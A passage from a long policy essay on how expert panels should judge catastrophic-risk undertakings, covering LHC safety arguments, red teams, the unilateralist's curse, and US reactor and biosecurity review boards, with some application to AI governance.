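For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. They saw no basis for assuming a figure that low, so they concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final. Many physicists would put the figure far lower, since a gap in a proof of safety does not create a mechanism for destroying the planet. A panel can use the formula to identify this disagreement, but not to settle it.

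It also helps to distinguish three ways an argument can fail. First, the background theory may be wrong. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. Second, the theory may be right but the model incomplete. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood nuclear reactions but left out one involving lithium-7, and the explosion was about two to four times as large as predicted. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Third, someone may make a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

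Several independent arguments for safety are better than one because the case for safety fails only if all of them do. The 2008 black-hole paper was stronger than its predecessors for this reason. But arguments often share assumptions. Kent noted that the evidence from the Moon and stars itself relied on theory, so a surprise in the theory could weaken both at once. A panel should therefore ask what each argument assumes as well as how many there are.

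### Judging the work and the people who did it

Arvidsson adapts four "deficiency factors" from Johnson to judge reliability without quantifying it. Two concern the scientific work and two concern the people behind it.

*Defective theoretical groundings* covers the possibility that the underlying science is mistaken. Reviewers would look at how long the theory has lasted and how often researchers have had to revise it. The black-hole argument would have done badly because it changed repeatedly in under ten years.

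*Faulty scientific work* means smaller errors in data, models or arithmetic. One example comes from the LHC's engineering, not its safety reviews. In 2007 a magnet unit failed violently during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 also missed the mistake.

*Credulity and neglect* concerns honest people who are too ready to believe good news. Arvidsson's example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. The investigators blamed NASA's culture as much as the physical failure, and found that managers had relied on past success and discouraged dissent. *Bias and influence* covers the reviewers' own interests, such as jobs, funding or research that depends on the project.

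The factors also affect one another, since a long argument with many judgement calls is more open to bias than a short one. As a check, Johnson suggests comparing what scientists say in defence of an experiment with what they say elsewhere. If a physicist treats Hawking radiation as certain in a safety review but as an open question in a grant application, the panel should ask for an explanation.

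This approach suits panels that include lawyers or other outsiders, because a person can spot a conflict of interest or a rushed review without understanding the physics. But it gives no way to combine the results. Most experiments at the frontier of a science rely on recent theory and complicated calculations, and the people who understand these are usually involved in the project. If those features were enough to stop a project, few would go ahead.

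Probabilities can still be useful without good data. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on public risk assessment, observes that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that decision-makers have to work with them whenever doing nothing is also a choice. A panel could give a wide probability range and use the deficiency factors to explain its width.

One practical way to find errors is to appoint opposing teams, as the physicist Francesco Calogero suggested in 2000 and Ord and colleagues later proposed. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, while a red team tries to show that the danger is real. The teams then criticise each other's work and revise their models over several rounds. Ord and colleagues think, though not on the basis of a trial, that methods like this, together with independent repetition of the calculations, could often reduce the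 chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

Staffing the red team would be difficult. CERN has said that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and many of the rest know them. Even Kent thanked CERN for financial support in the paper that criticised its panel. Red-team members can have some ties to CERN, but they need a clear instruction to look for danger and some assurance that finding it will not harm their careers. Conflict-of-interest rules can help provide that assurance.

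### When to stop doubting

If every argument might contain a mistake, so might every check on it. Arvidsson discusses this objection with reference to the mathematician Olle Häggström. A reviewer who discounts a safety report because it may contain hidden errors can discount the corrected report for the same reason, and this can continue indefinitely. The same doubt also seems to apply to everything. Häggström asks whether he should sharpen a pencil with a kitchen knife. Known physics suggests that this cannot destroy the planet, but known physics could be badly wrong.

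Ord and his co-authors reply that nobody has a plausible mechanism for a pencil to end the world. Without one, not acting seems just as likely to cause the disaster as acting, so the two possibilities cancel out. The colliders were different because physicists had published papers in which strangelets or small black holes were possible. As a starting point, then, a panel should investigate when someone can describe how the harm would happen, and it can ignore the bare possibility that science is wrong about everything.

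Their answer on when to stop is less complete. Each independent argument reduces the remaining doubt, and a panel can stop when that doubt is small compared with the stakes. But deciding what counts as small raises the question of acceptable risk again. The regulator or legislature therefore has to set the limit before the panel begins. Otherwise the experts will choose one themselves, perhaps without saying so.

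The delay that Arvidsson proposes for doubtful cases would also give other scientists time to look for flaws in the assessment. He thinks even a century might be reasonable, given humanity's possible future. Ord once suggested a delay of ten to fifty years for the LHC. Waiting can reveal mistakes, as the five years before Tegmark and Bostrom's paper show. But it achieves little if nobody is working on the problem, and specialists may lose interest in a project that won't start in their lifetimes. A shorter delay with a funded red team would probably reveal more errors than a long delay without one.

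*Big Bang, Low Bar* considers the related worry that people could block almost anything by describing a sufficiently enormous disaster. It answers that this has little bearing on AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The chance of a hidden error in the analysis matters most when the reported risk is extremely low. If a panel already puts the risk at 10 per cent, that small chance hardly changes the total.

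### Advice, reasons and vetoes

The regulator also needs to know what it must do with the panel's answer. An advisory opinion leaves the decision with officials who answer to a government, and they can weigh costs and benefits that the panel did not consider. They can also ignore inconvenient advice, and nobody outside will know if the opinion is confidential.

A duty to publish reasons makes that harder, because legislators, journalists and sometimes courts can examine them. If such a duty had applied at Brookhaven, the government would have had to say whether it still considered the experiment acceptable, and why, when Busza's group withdrew its claims about a comfortable margin. For this to work, the law would also have to send a case back to the panel whenever someone substantially revises the risk assessment.

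If the panel's opinion is binding, a government cannot overrule the experts under commercial or political pressure. Posner wanted his federal board's opinions to be binding, as those of Wilson's body of experts would be. In the passage Arvidsson quotes, a project would be forbidden if the board found that it created "an undue risk to human survival". The board would have to answer all three questions, since judging whether a risk is "undue" means estimating it and then deciding how much of it the public should bear.

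Drug regulation offers a working alternative. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to run trials of a drug, then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. The FDA often consults committees of outside experts, but their votes do not bind it. Because the agency usually demands stronger evidence than companies would demand of themselves, they test more than they otherwise would. They also have reason to keep the agency's trust, because they want approval for their next drug.

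A panel that only gives advice can have considerable influence if the regulator it advises can refuse permission. When the panel's members say an assessment needs another independent calculation, the applicant has a strong incentive to provide one. At RHIC, by contrast, the laboratory chose the reviewers whose work helped to secure the collider's authorisation.

The comparison with medicines has limits. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials can involve enough patients to show how often they occur. No trial can measure the chance that a collider will destroy the Earth. For undertakings of that kind, the panel has to rely largely on its judgement of the argument, where a drug regulator could use data.

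The force of an opinion could also vary with the question. If the panel found the risk assessment unreliable, its finding could be binding, and the regulator could not authorise the undertaking until the applicant had corrected the assessment. The panel could give a range for the likelihood of harm, and the regulator would have to publish reasons for using a different one. The regulator would still decide whether the risk was acceptable, within limits set by elected politicians, but the panel could describe what people stand to gain or lose.

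Under this arrangement, a favourable opinion would never oblige the regulator to approve a project. If the panel found the LHC assessment sound, a government could still decide that no discovery was worth the remaining risk. But an overcautious panel could delay a project indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more checks. To prevent that, the law could require the panel to name the specific flaw or missing evidence, and to rule within a fixed time once the applicant had responded.

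## Reasons for national and for international composition

Governments will care who controls a panel that can delay a project until the applicant supplies better evidence. Some writers want an international panel for the most dangerous undertakings because the harm could reach every country. Others favour national panels because states have the courts and inspectors that can stop a laboratory. Both sides rely mainly on models, arithmetic and proposals, and much less on the record of working panels.

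### Nationality, appointment and legal force

Governments can decide separately which countries a panel's members come from, who appoints them and which law gives their answer force. People often call a panel international when they mean only that its members come from several countries.

If Britain appointed nine foreign virologists to advise HSE, its workplace safety regulator, they would still be a national panel, because British ministers could replace them. If the World Health Organization appointed them instead, the panel would be international. Parliament could give that panel power in Britain by forbidding HSE to consent to class 4 work until the panel had found the risk assessment reliable, but Parliament could also repeal that law. If a treaty required Britain to follow the panel, repeal would breach the treaty.

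An international appointer does not guarantee independence either. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation, yet it staffed the collider's safety group from within.

### Harm outside the host state

A hypothetical undertaking would bring its host state a benefit of 10 units but carry a one-in-1,000 chance of a worldwide loss of 100,000 units. The host would bear 5 per cent of that loss.

| | Host state | Whole world |
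|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 10 | 10 |
| Loss if the accident happens | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected loss | 5 | 100 |
| Benefit minus expected loss | +5 | −90 |

A national panel that counts only its own country's gains and losses would support the project, while a panel that counts everyone's would oppose it, even if they agreed completely about the science. The host country gains on balance if the chance of an accident is below 1 in 500, but the world gains only if it is below 1 in 10,000. If the chance is between those figures, the host would approve projects that leave humanity worse off.

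The example assumes that all the benefit stays at home. When other countries also benefit, a national panel can be too strict as well as too lenient. If the work also led to a vaccine worth 200 to other countries, but the host's own benefit were only 4, the host's panel would reject the project because the expected loss at home is 5, even though the world as a whole would gain.

A defender of national panels can answer that a legislature need only tell its panel to count foreign losses, and not necessarily in full. Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, point out that concern about global catastrophes does not require perfect impartiality, because people who count themselves double and everyone else equally will reach almost the same view as people who count everyone equally. In the example, the host should refuse even if it gives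 a foreign loss only slightly more than 5 per cent of the weight it gives the same loss at home. If the host told foreign experts to consider only its own interests, however, they should give the same answer as local experts.

States may have a legal duty to protect foreigners in this way. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together oblige states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, though this is not settled law. Without an enforceable duty, a government that wanted a project badly enough could change its panel's instructions, and foreigners would have little recourse. Panel members appointed by other states would have more reason to object.

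Harm to other countries cannot justify international control of everything that causes it. *Putting Global Governance in Its Place* lists education policy, motorway speed limits and petrol taxes among the national policies that affect other countries. Stiglitz and Rodrik (2024), in *Rethinking Global Governance*, conclude that it would be impractical and undesirable to discipline all such policies internationally. Such harm is a much stronger reason for international control when an undertaking could kill people in every country, so it supports an international panel for the top tier at most.

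### Applicants who move

An applicant can escape a strict regulator by moving abroad, as the would-be cloner Richard Seed threatened to do. *Emerging Technologies* (Wilson, 2012), an essay that preceded the treaty proposal, concluded that any treaty on such technologies should be truly global. Governments may also relax their rules to attract or keep an industry. The United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that uncoordinated AI rules could lead to such a race to the bottom.

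Some undertakings can move abroad to avoid an unwelcome ruling much more easily than others. CERN could not have moved its collider, but a virologist can work in any country with a suitable laboratory.

Shared rules, not a panel's international membership, stop developers from moving abroad to avoid regulation. States can agree on such rules while keeping their own panels. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose certifying jurisdictions that meet minimum standards for advanced AI, with import and export controls as the incentive. Certified states could, for example, refuse to sell specialised hardware to uncertified ones, so a developer who moved to an uncertified state would struggle to get equipment. This would work less well for an experiment that needs only common supplies.

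One country's law can also influence developers elsewhere. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests that Britain could do this through well-designed rules that others copy or choose to meet, but warns the government against asserting too much power outside its jurisdiction.

Universal rules seem unlikely. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments and companies to weigh the risk of relocation against the drawbacks of fragmented rules. This may produce common rules within clubs of countries with similar interests, though rivalry will make even that harder. An international panel set up by such a club would have no authority over lenient states outside the club.

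### The unilateralist's curse

The spillover calculation assumed that a state puts its own people first. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that unilateral action can cause trouble even if every state cares equally about everyone. It imagines that each of the 20 most technologically advanced nations could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good. The most optimistic nation disagrees and goes ahead, in effect deciding for them all, and the average temperature falls by almost a degree.

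When any member of a group can act alone, and each acts on its own honest estimate, the group will take harmful actions too often. This is called the *unilateralist's curse*. A historical example is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, each decision-maker's estimate equals the true value of the action plus a random error. If the true value is negative, there is some chance that the error is large enough to make the action look worthwhile. The chance that at least one decision-maker is misled is:

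P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

- N is the number of decision-makers.
- p is the chance that any one of them wrongly approves.
- P is the chance that at least one does.

Suppose 20 national panels each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving an undertaking. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one approves is about 64 per cent. To reduce that to 5 per cent, each panel would have to cut its error rate to about a quarter of 1 per cent. The calculation should count only panels in states where someone could carry out the undertaking. For a giant collider, there may be one or two such states.

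The result depends heavily on the errors being independent. If all 20 panels read the same evidence and always made the same mistakes, the chance that any of them wrongly approved would be only 5 per cent. In a more realistic intermediate case, a flaw in the common evidence might have a 2.5 per cent chance of misleading every panel, and each panel might have a further 2.5 per cent chance of making its own mistake. Each panel would still be wrong about 5 per cent of the time, but the chance of at least one wrongful approval would be about 41 per cent.

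If panels tend to make the same mistakes, the chance of at least one wrongful approval falls, but no individual panel becomes more accurate, and no panel is left to object when a shared mistake occurs. Sharing evidence helps more if it also corrects errors. If it cut each panel's error rate from 5 to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one wrongful approval among 20 panels would be about 18 per cent, even if their errors were independent.

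Bostrom and his co-authors regard sharing data and reasoning as a first defence, but a limited one. The parties may not know who else is considering the same action, the data may be dangerous to circulate, and people still disagree after thorough briefing and discussion. As another defence, each panel can require a larger expected benefit before approving, which it can do without communicating with the others. In one version of their model, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate. With two decision-makers, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least 1. A national panel could apply this by asking how many other states might be considering the same undertaking.

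An international panel with the same 5 per cent error rate would replace 20 chances of a mistake with one, but only if every state had to obey it. If its opinion were advisory, each of the 20 regulators could still decide for itself. If 19 states obeyed and one decided for itself, also with a 5 per cent error rate, the chance of a wrongful approval would be about 10 per cent. With five such states it would be about 26 per cent. Partial obedience would therefore still help, though the states that refused would probably be those most eager to proceed.

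Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to accept a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. The authors see a case for excluding the fifth from the vote, partly to give nations a reason to commit to the outcome. But exclusion would not stop the project. It is also hard to persuade every state to join a panel with binding powers. In *Fragmentation and the Future*, Cihon and Kemp give the difficulty of setting demanding rules while getting enough states to take part as one argument against centralising AI governance.

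Much progress came from people who acted against prevailing opinion, as Bostrom and his co-authors concede, and this is an objection to the whole argument. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on that concession. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset the discouragement. For an undertaking that could end humanity, past successes are a poor guide, because no later success could make up for one failure.

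### Expertise and consent

Few countries have enough specialists to judge every dangerous technology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers in the United States produced 64.5 per cent of notable AI models in 2024, and developers in China 24.2 per cent. If 20 governments each set up a panel on such a subject, they would compete for the same few people. They might also consult the same ones, so their 20 opinions would amount to far fewer than 20 independent checks. A single international panel would use those people's time better.

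However, a national panel can recruit foreigners without a treaty. The shortage of experts is therefore a good reason to appoint experts of any nationality, but a weaker reason to let other governments choose them. A state with hardly any specialists of its own has more to gain from an international panel, since it may be unable to judge which foreign experts to trust.

Another issue is whether the people put at risk consent. In his 2012 essay, Wilson argued that all countries should set the acceptable level of risk because a global catastrophe threatens everyone. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of an action that only three parties can carry out. Two of the three favour it, so a vote among them would approve it, even though almost all of the millions it would affect are opposed. They add that limiting the vote to parties able to act may bias the result, because others may have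 decided against the action long ago and never developed the means. By that reasoning, a panel appointed only by states with advanced biotechnology might be too favourable to biotechnology.

Giving a country a seat on an expert panel is still a poor substitute for its people's consent. Nobody elects the panel's members, and many of the governments that would appoint them are also unelected. A Peruvian virologist who is qualified to check a calculation has no authority to accept a risk on behalf of 34 million Peruvians. Consent matters most when governments decide how much risk is acceptable. States could negotiate that limit together and leave national panels to judge whether a particular undertaking stays within it.

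### Legal authority and voters

A national regulator can inspect a laboratory, withdraw its permit and ask a court to punish its managers. International bodies usually have to rely on states to do these things. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate efforts to align national AI rules and technical standards.

Existing treaties on biotechnology leave much to each government. According to Wilson, the Cartagena Protocol, which covers modified organisms, requires countries to assess risk only as far as their own protection goals demand. If a dangerous organism escapes and threatens other countries, the state responsible only has to notify them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system for verifying compliance.

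However, states can lend their authority to an international panel. Wilson's treaty would require every member to pass laws on laboratory safety and dangerous publications, which national officials would enforce while an international body monitored compliance. The need for national enforcement is therefore no reason to leave the appointment of experts to individual states.

Accountability to voters is a more direct argument for national appointment. If a national panel repeatedly blocks valuable research or approves reckless projects, voters can elect a government that will replace the panel. They have almost no influence over a panel that 50 governments appoint together. But in the spillover example, 95 per cent of the harm falls on people who cannot vote in the host state. Voters there might reward ministers for approving the project, because their country expects to gain. Voters also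 punish governments mainly after a mistake, which is too late if the mistake kills everyone.

### Speed, secrecy and deadlock

International agreement takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major national legislation typically takes years. It adds that international coordination can involve long negotiations and leaves countries less room to experiment with different rules. Cihon and Kemp also warn that a central institution could be slow and brittle.

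However long states take to negotiate a treaty on an international panel's powers, the panel could then decide cases to a deadline, such as the 90 days that the new American policy sets for its national panel. Delay also does more harm in some fields than in others. Delaying a collider by a year postpones some discoveries, but delaying vaccine research by a month during an epidemic could lead to thousands of deaths. Experimenting with rules becomes less useful as the possible harm grows, because regulators cannot learn from an accident that nobody survives. They can still compare procedures on less dangerous work.

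Secrecy is harder to maintain with an international panel. A government may refuse to show foreign experts a weapons design or the recipe for a lethal virus, sometimes for good reason. The formula for the unilateralist's curse also applies to leaks. If each of 20 panel members had an independent 1 per cent chance of disclosing a dangerous secret, there would be about an 18 per cent chance that at least one would disclose it. In the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

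A large national panel could leak secrets too, and a government can limit what any expert takes away. It might let foreign members read documents only at the laboratory, or show them the safety calculations without the recipe. But some risk assessments make little sense without the dangerous details. Secrecy also hides weak arguments and conflicts of interest, so foreign reviewers may be most needed in states that resist them.

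Wilson expected countries to want a veto over an international body of experts. Vetoes could cause deadlock through the unilateralist's curse in reverse, where one member's mistaken objection blocks a worthwhile undertaking. If 20 states each had a veto and an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, they would block such an undertaking about 64 per cent of the time. Bostrom and his co-authors compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. Some vetoes protect national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good.

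Majority voting reduces this problem. If the 20 states voted independently, the chance of at least 11 wrongly objecting would be less than one in a billion. Real votes would be much less reliable, because members who rely on the same research tend to share its errors. States might also refuse to join a panel that could outvote them on a matter of national security.

If an undertaking needs the panel's approval, a single veto stops it, but if it may go ahead unless the panel forbids it, a state could use its veto to shield its own dangerous project. Any treaty that gives states a veto therefore has to specify whether an undertaking may proceed when the panel cannot agree.

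### Four factors for choosing what to internationalise

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from the Institute for Law & AI and other organisations, tries to identify which parts of AI governance most need international cooperation. It uses four factors that give states a reason to cooperate. The framework concerns AI policy in general, so applying it to authorisation panels is an analogy.

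| Factor | Meaning | Consequence for an authorisation panel |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border externalities | Harm reaches countries that did not create it | A national panel may ignore foreign losses |
| Regulatory arbitrage | Firms relocate to avoid stricter rules | A refusal may only move the undertaking |
| Uneven governance capacity | Some states lack the means to regulate well | Some national panels may lack experts |
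| Interoperability | Incompatible national standards split markets or weaken safety measures | Panels may repeat work or put the same case in different tiers |

Besides the arguments about danger, differences between national rules give a practical reason for an international panel. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for common technical standards, notes that the same AI system may count as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so developers face duplicate assessments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) says inconsistent national rules may also make developers unwilling to export powerful systems to some countries. Shared definitions and tests could prevent much of this without a shared panel.

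Dennis and colleagues applied the factors to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from internationalising oversight of companies that supply computing power, the tracing of AI-generated content, model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, chip distribution and bias reduction. Model evaluations and risk management protocols come closest to the work of an authorisation panel. But states could agree on how to test a model and still decide separately whether to authorise it.

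The framework covers what motivates states to cooperate, so consent is not one of its four factors. A poor country with no AI industry would suffer from a global catastrophe like any other country and has a strong claim to be heard, but it can offer the leading states little in return for a seat on a panel.

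## How national panels have worked

A state can support its panel with inspectors, courts and public money. In the United States, one panel with such support has advised on nuclear reactors since the 1950s, and another has advised on dangerous biological research since 2005. A Senate bill would create a third panel with the power to block federal funding, but Congress has not passed it.

| | Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity | Life Sciences Research Security Board |
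|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | Government charter, and since 2022 a statute requiring the board | Bill awaiting a Senate vote |
| Who appoints members | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Secretary of Health and Human Services | President |
| Size | Up to 15 | Up to 25 voting members | 9 |
| Main work | Reactor applications and safety standards | Policy on risky biological research | Individual funding decisions |
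| Force of its opinions | Advisory | Advisory | Binding on federal agencies |

### The reactor committee

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to advise the commission on "the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on proposed safety standards. The commissioners appoint the committee's members for four-year terms. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee reports directly to the commissioners and is independent of the agency's staff. It can therefore criticise the staff's work as well as the applicant's.

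A company that wants to build a reactor sends the NRC an application containing a safety analysis, and the NRC's staff write their own evaluation. The Act requires the committee to review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor, so neither the company nor the staff can skip its review. Members question both the company and the staff, usually in public, and anyone may ask to speak at a meeting. The members' expertise includes earthquakes, digital controls, human error and calculating accident probabilities.

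The committee then sends the commissioners a report, which the NRC must add to the application's record and make public, apart from any classified material. The commissioners must wait for the report, but they don't have to follow it. The US drug regulator doesn't have to follow the advice of its outside committees either.

Congress introduced the duty to publish after a dispute in 1956 over Fermi 1, an experimental reactor that a company wanted to build on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The committee, which then had no basis in statute, reported that it lacked enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It issued a construction permit despite the report, which it at first kept from the public.

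In 1957 Congress gave the committee a permanent legal basis, made its reviews of power reactors compulsory and required it to publish its reports, but left its opinions advisory. The Supreme Court upheld the Fermi permit in 1961. Five years later, part of the reactor's fuel melted when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. Nobody outside the plant was harmed. The committee had complained of missing evidence but had not predicted this failure, so the accident does not prove it right. Still, the dispute shows why a duty to publish is valuable even when a regulator can reject the advice. The 1957 law gave Canadians no seat on the committee, although Canada lies across the lake from the reactor.

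### The 2025 executive order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which called for the committee's functions to shrink to the minimum the law requires and for its reviews to focus on novel or noteworthy issues. The committee began applying the order in June 2025 at the commissioners' direction, according to the NRC, and its subcommittees now meet only when the committee needs to review a specific issue.

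The NRC regards reviews of new reactors and of proposed safety standards as the only work the law requires of the committee. PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Slimmed-Down Nuclear Plant Safety Review*, a summary of an official notice, reports that the committee takes on other work only if the commissioners direct it to. The committee can no longer decide for itself to examine a worrying pattern at old plants, although the Act mentions the hazards of existing reactors.

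The committee still receives new designs for review. It scheduled a review of the construction permit for the Kemmerer plant in Wyoming for November 2025, and was due to discuss rules for very small reactors in May 2026. Its June 2026 agenda included construction plans for the Clinch River project in Tennessee, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Safety Panel Schedules June Review Meeting*.

A president could narrow the committee's work by order, but only Congress can remove the reviews that the Act requires. The narrower role may give members more time for unfamiliar designs, but it could also lead them to miss ordinary mistakes, like the design error behind CERN's 2007 magnet failure. The commissioners choose the members and decide whether to reappoint them, so a member who wants another term has some reason not to annoy the commissioners.

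### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier led one team, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had supported both projects.

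Fouchier submitted his results to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether the journals should publish them. The board had played no part in authorising the experiments, and the viruses already existed by the time it saw the papers. It could reduce the chance that someone else would copy the work, but not the risk that the original viruses would escape.

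In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding, but the journals delayed publication while officials looked for a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in similar experiments, which they later extended to about a year.

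NIH was hardly neutral. It had paid for the experiments, and it also provided the board's staff. Wain-Hobson, in *Risky Research Review Bill*, recalls that NIH defended the work in the *Washington Post* as a risk worth taking before other virologists could read the papers.

### The Geneva meeting and the second vote

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the same papers. The group included Fouchier and Kawaoka, and most members were flu researchers or public health officials. They concluded that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review laboratory safety. They thought withholding the details was impractical because nobody had a workable system for deciding who could see them or for keeping them secret.

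The meeting also gave weight to the chance that countries where H5N1 circulates might use the published mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in poultry, a benefit that mattered most outside the United States. Fouchier's team had started with a virus from Indonesia, a country with many human cases. The American board could take Indonesia's interests into account, but Indonesia had no part in choosing the board's members. The Geneva group represented more countries, though it too relied heavily on people who did this kind of research or used its results.

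The American board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's in full. It also recommended, by 12 votes to 6, that Fouchier publish his data, methods and conclusions after further changes to the text. The government accepted the advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

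In a letter to NIH in April 2012, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who had voted with the minority, alleged that officials had chosen the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. He complained that the board had heard mainly from people with an interest in the research or its publication, and too little from disinterested experts who might have challenged them. He also thought the board had put off the harder question of what to do about the next such paper.

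The members had other reasons to change their minds. The authors had revised their papers, and Fouchier had explained that his virus, when it spread through the air, was less deadly to ferrets than early reports suggested. The board also cited new evidence that the findings could help countries monitor bird flu, and the government had just issued a new policy on such research. It is unclear from the votes how much the choice of speakers mattered. An opposing team like the one Ord and colleagues proposed would have made the second opinion more convincing, whatever the board decided.

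The Dutch government had more legal power over Fouchier's paper than the American board, which could only make recommendations. It required him to obtain an export licence before he sent the final version to *Science*, and it could have refused one under Dutch law. It granted the licence in April.

### The biosecurity board in 2026

Congress strengthened the board's legal basis in December 2022. The statute, which PolicyRisk's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* reproduces, requires the health secretary to maintain the board through the director of NIH. The board's voting members must include experts in ethics and national security as well as biology. But the statute gives the board no power to block an experiment or a paper.

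The board still depends on the agency whose research it may criticise. Under the charter in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, an NIH employee calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda and can adjourn a meeting in the public interest. Osterholm's complaint concerned this kind of control. The charter estimates that the board costs about $147,000 a year, plus one-fifth of a staff member's time.

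Under the same charter, the board is expected to meet about three times a year. NIH's list, which omits the closed sessions of March 2012, shows 28 meetings between June 2005 and November 2024. It shows none between January 2020 and February 2022, when the COVID-19 pandemic made laboratory safety a major political issue. The board may have worked between formal meetings, but it could not call a formal meeting itself.

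In September 2026 NIH's website still displayed the board's charter filed on 7 April 2024, which was due to expire after two years unless the government renewed it. The site listed five voting members, out of the 25 the charter allows, and no meetings since November 2024. The law still requires a board, so an expired charter would not abolish it, but a board with so few members and no recent meetings listed could hardly review urgent cases. Its current assignment, on computer models that might help someone design a dangerous pathogen, refers to the 2024 research policy, which the government has since replaced. The government set up a separate panel to review cases under the new policy.

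### A board that could refuse the money

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would remove both weaknesses that the bird flu case exposed. Its Life Sciences Research Security Board, independent of NIH, would review experiments before they received federal money. Congress would authorise $30 million a year for it, about 160 times the estimated cost of the biosecurity board and its staff.

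The President would appoint nine US citizens: six life scientists, two national security experts and one biosafety expert. One of the life scientists would be the full-time executive director. Nobody who had been a federal employee in the previous three years could serve. At most four members at a time could be current or former employees or subcontractors of certain agencies, including the NIH institute that funds research on infectious diseases. The President could remove members only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct, and would have to explain each removal to Congress within ten days.

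A majority of the board would have to approve high-risk life sciences research before a federal agency could fund it. Such research includes experiments that might make certain dangerous pathogens more contagious or more harmful. The board would have 120 days to decide. It could also set minimum safety measures, stop federal funding for work already under way and examine classified projects. If an agency disputed whether a project was high-risk, the board would make the final decision.

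The bill's drafters left the experts to answer all three questions that a regulator can ask about safety. Members would have to consider eleven factors, none decisive by itself, including whether the expected benefits outweigh the risks and whether safer methods could produce the same benefits. Wain-Hobson, who supports the bill, admits that nobody has found a practical way to weigh the risks of such research against its benefits. The board would therefore have to make that judgement itself, and Congress would not set a limit on acceptable risk.

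In an emergency, an agency could fund the research temporarily if the board had not answered an expedited request within 15 days. This would keep a slow board from delaying urgent vaccine work. But the board would have to decide fastest during an outbreak, when the experiments would be most attractive, and the laboratory might already have made the virus by the time the board refused the project.

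### Objections to the bill

Supporters argue that NIH cannot be trusted to review its own grants. Representative Morgan Griffith cited EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation, in a statement from the office of Senator Rand Paul, the bill's main sponsor. NIH had funded EcoHealth's work on coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China and had decided that the work did not need special review.

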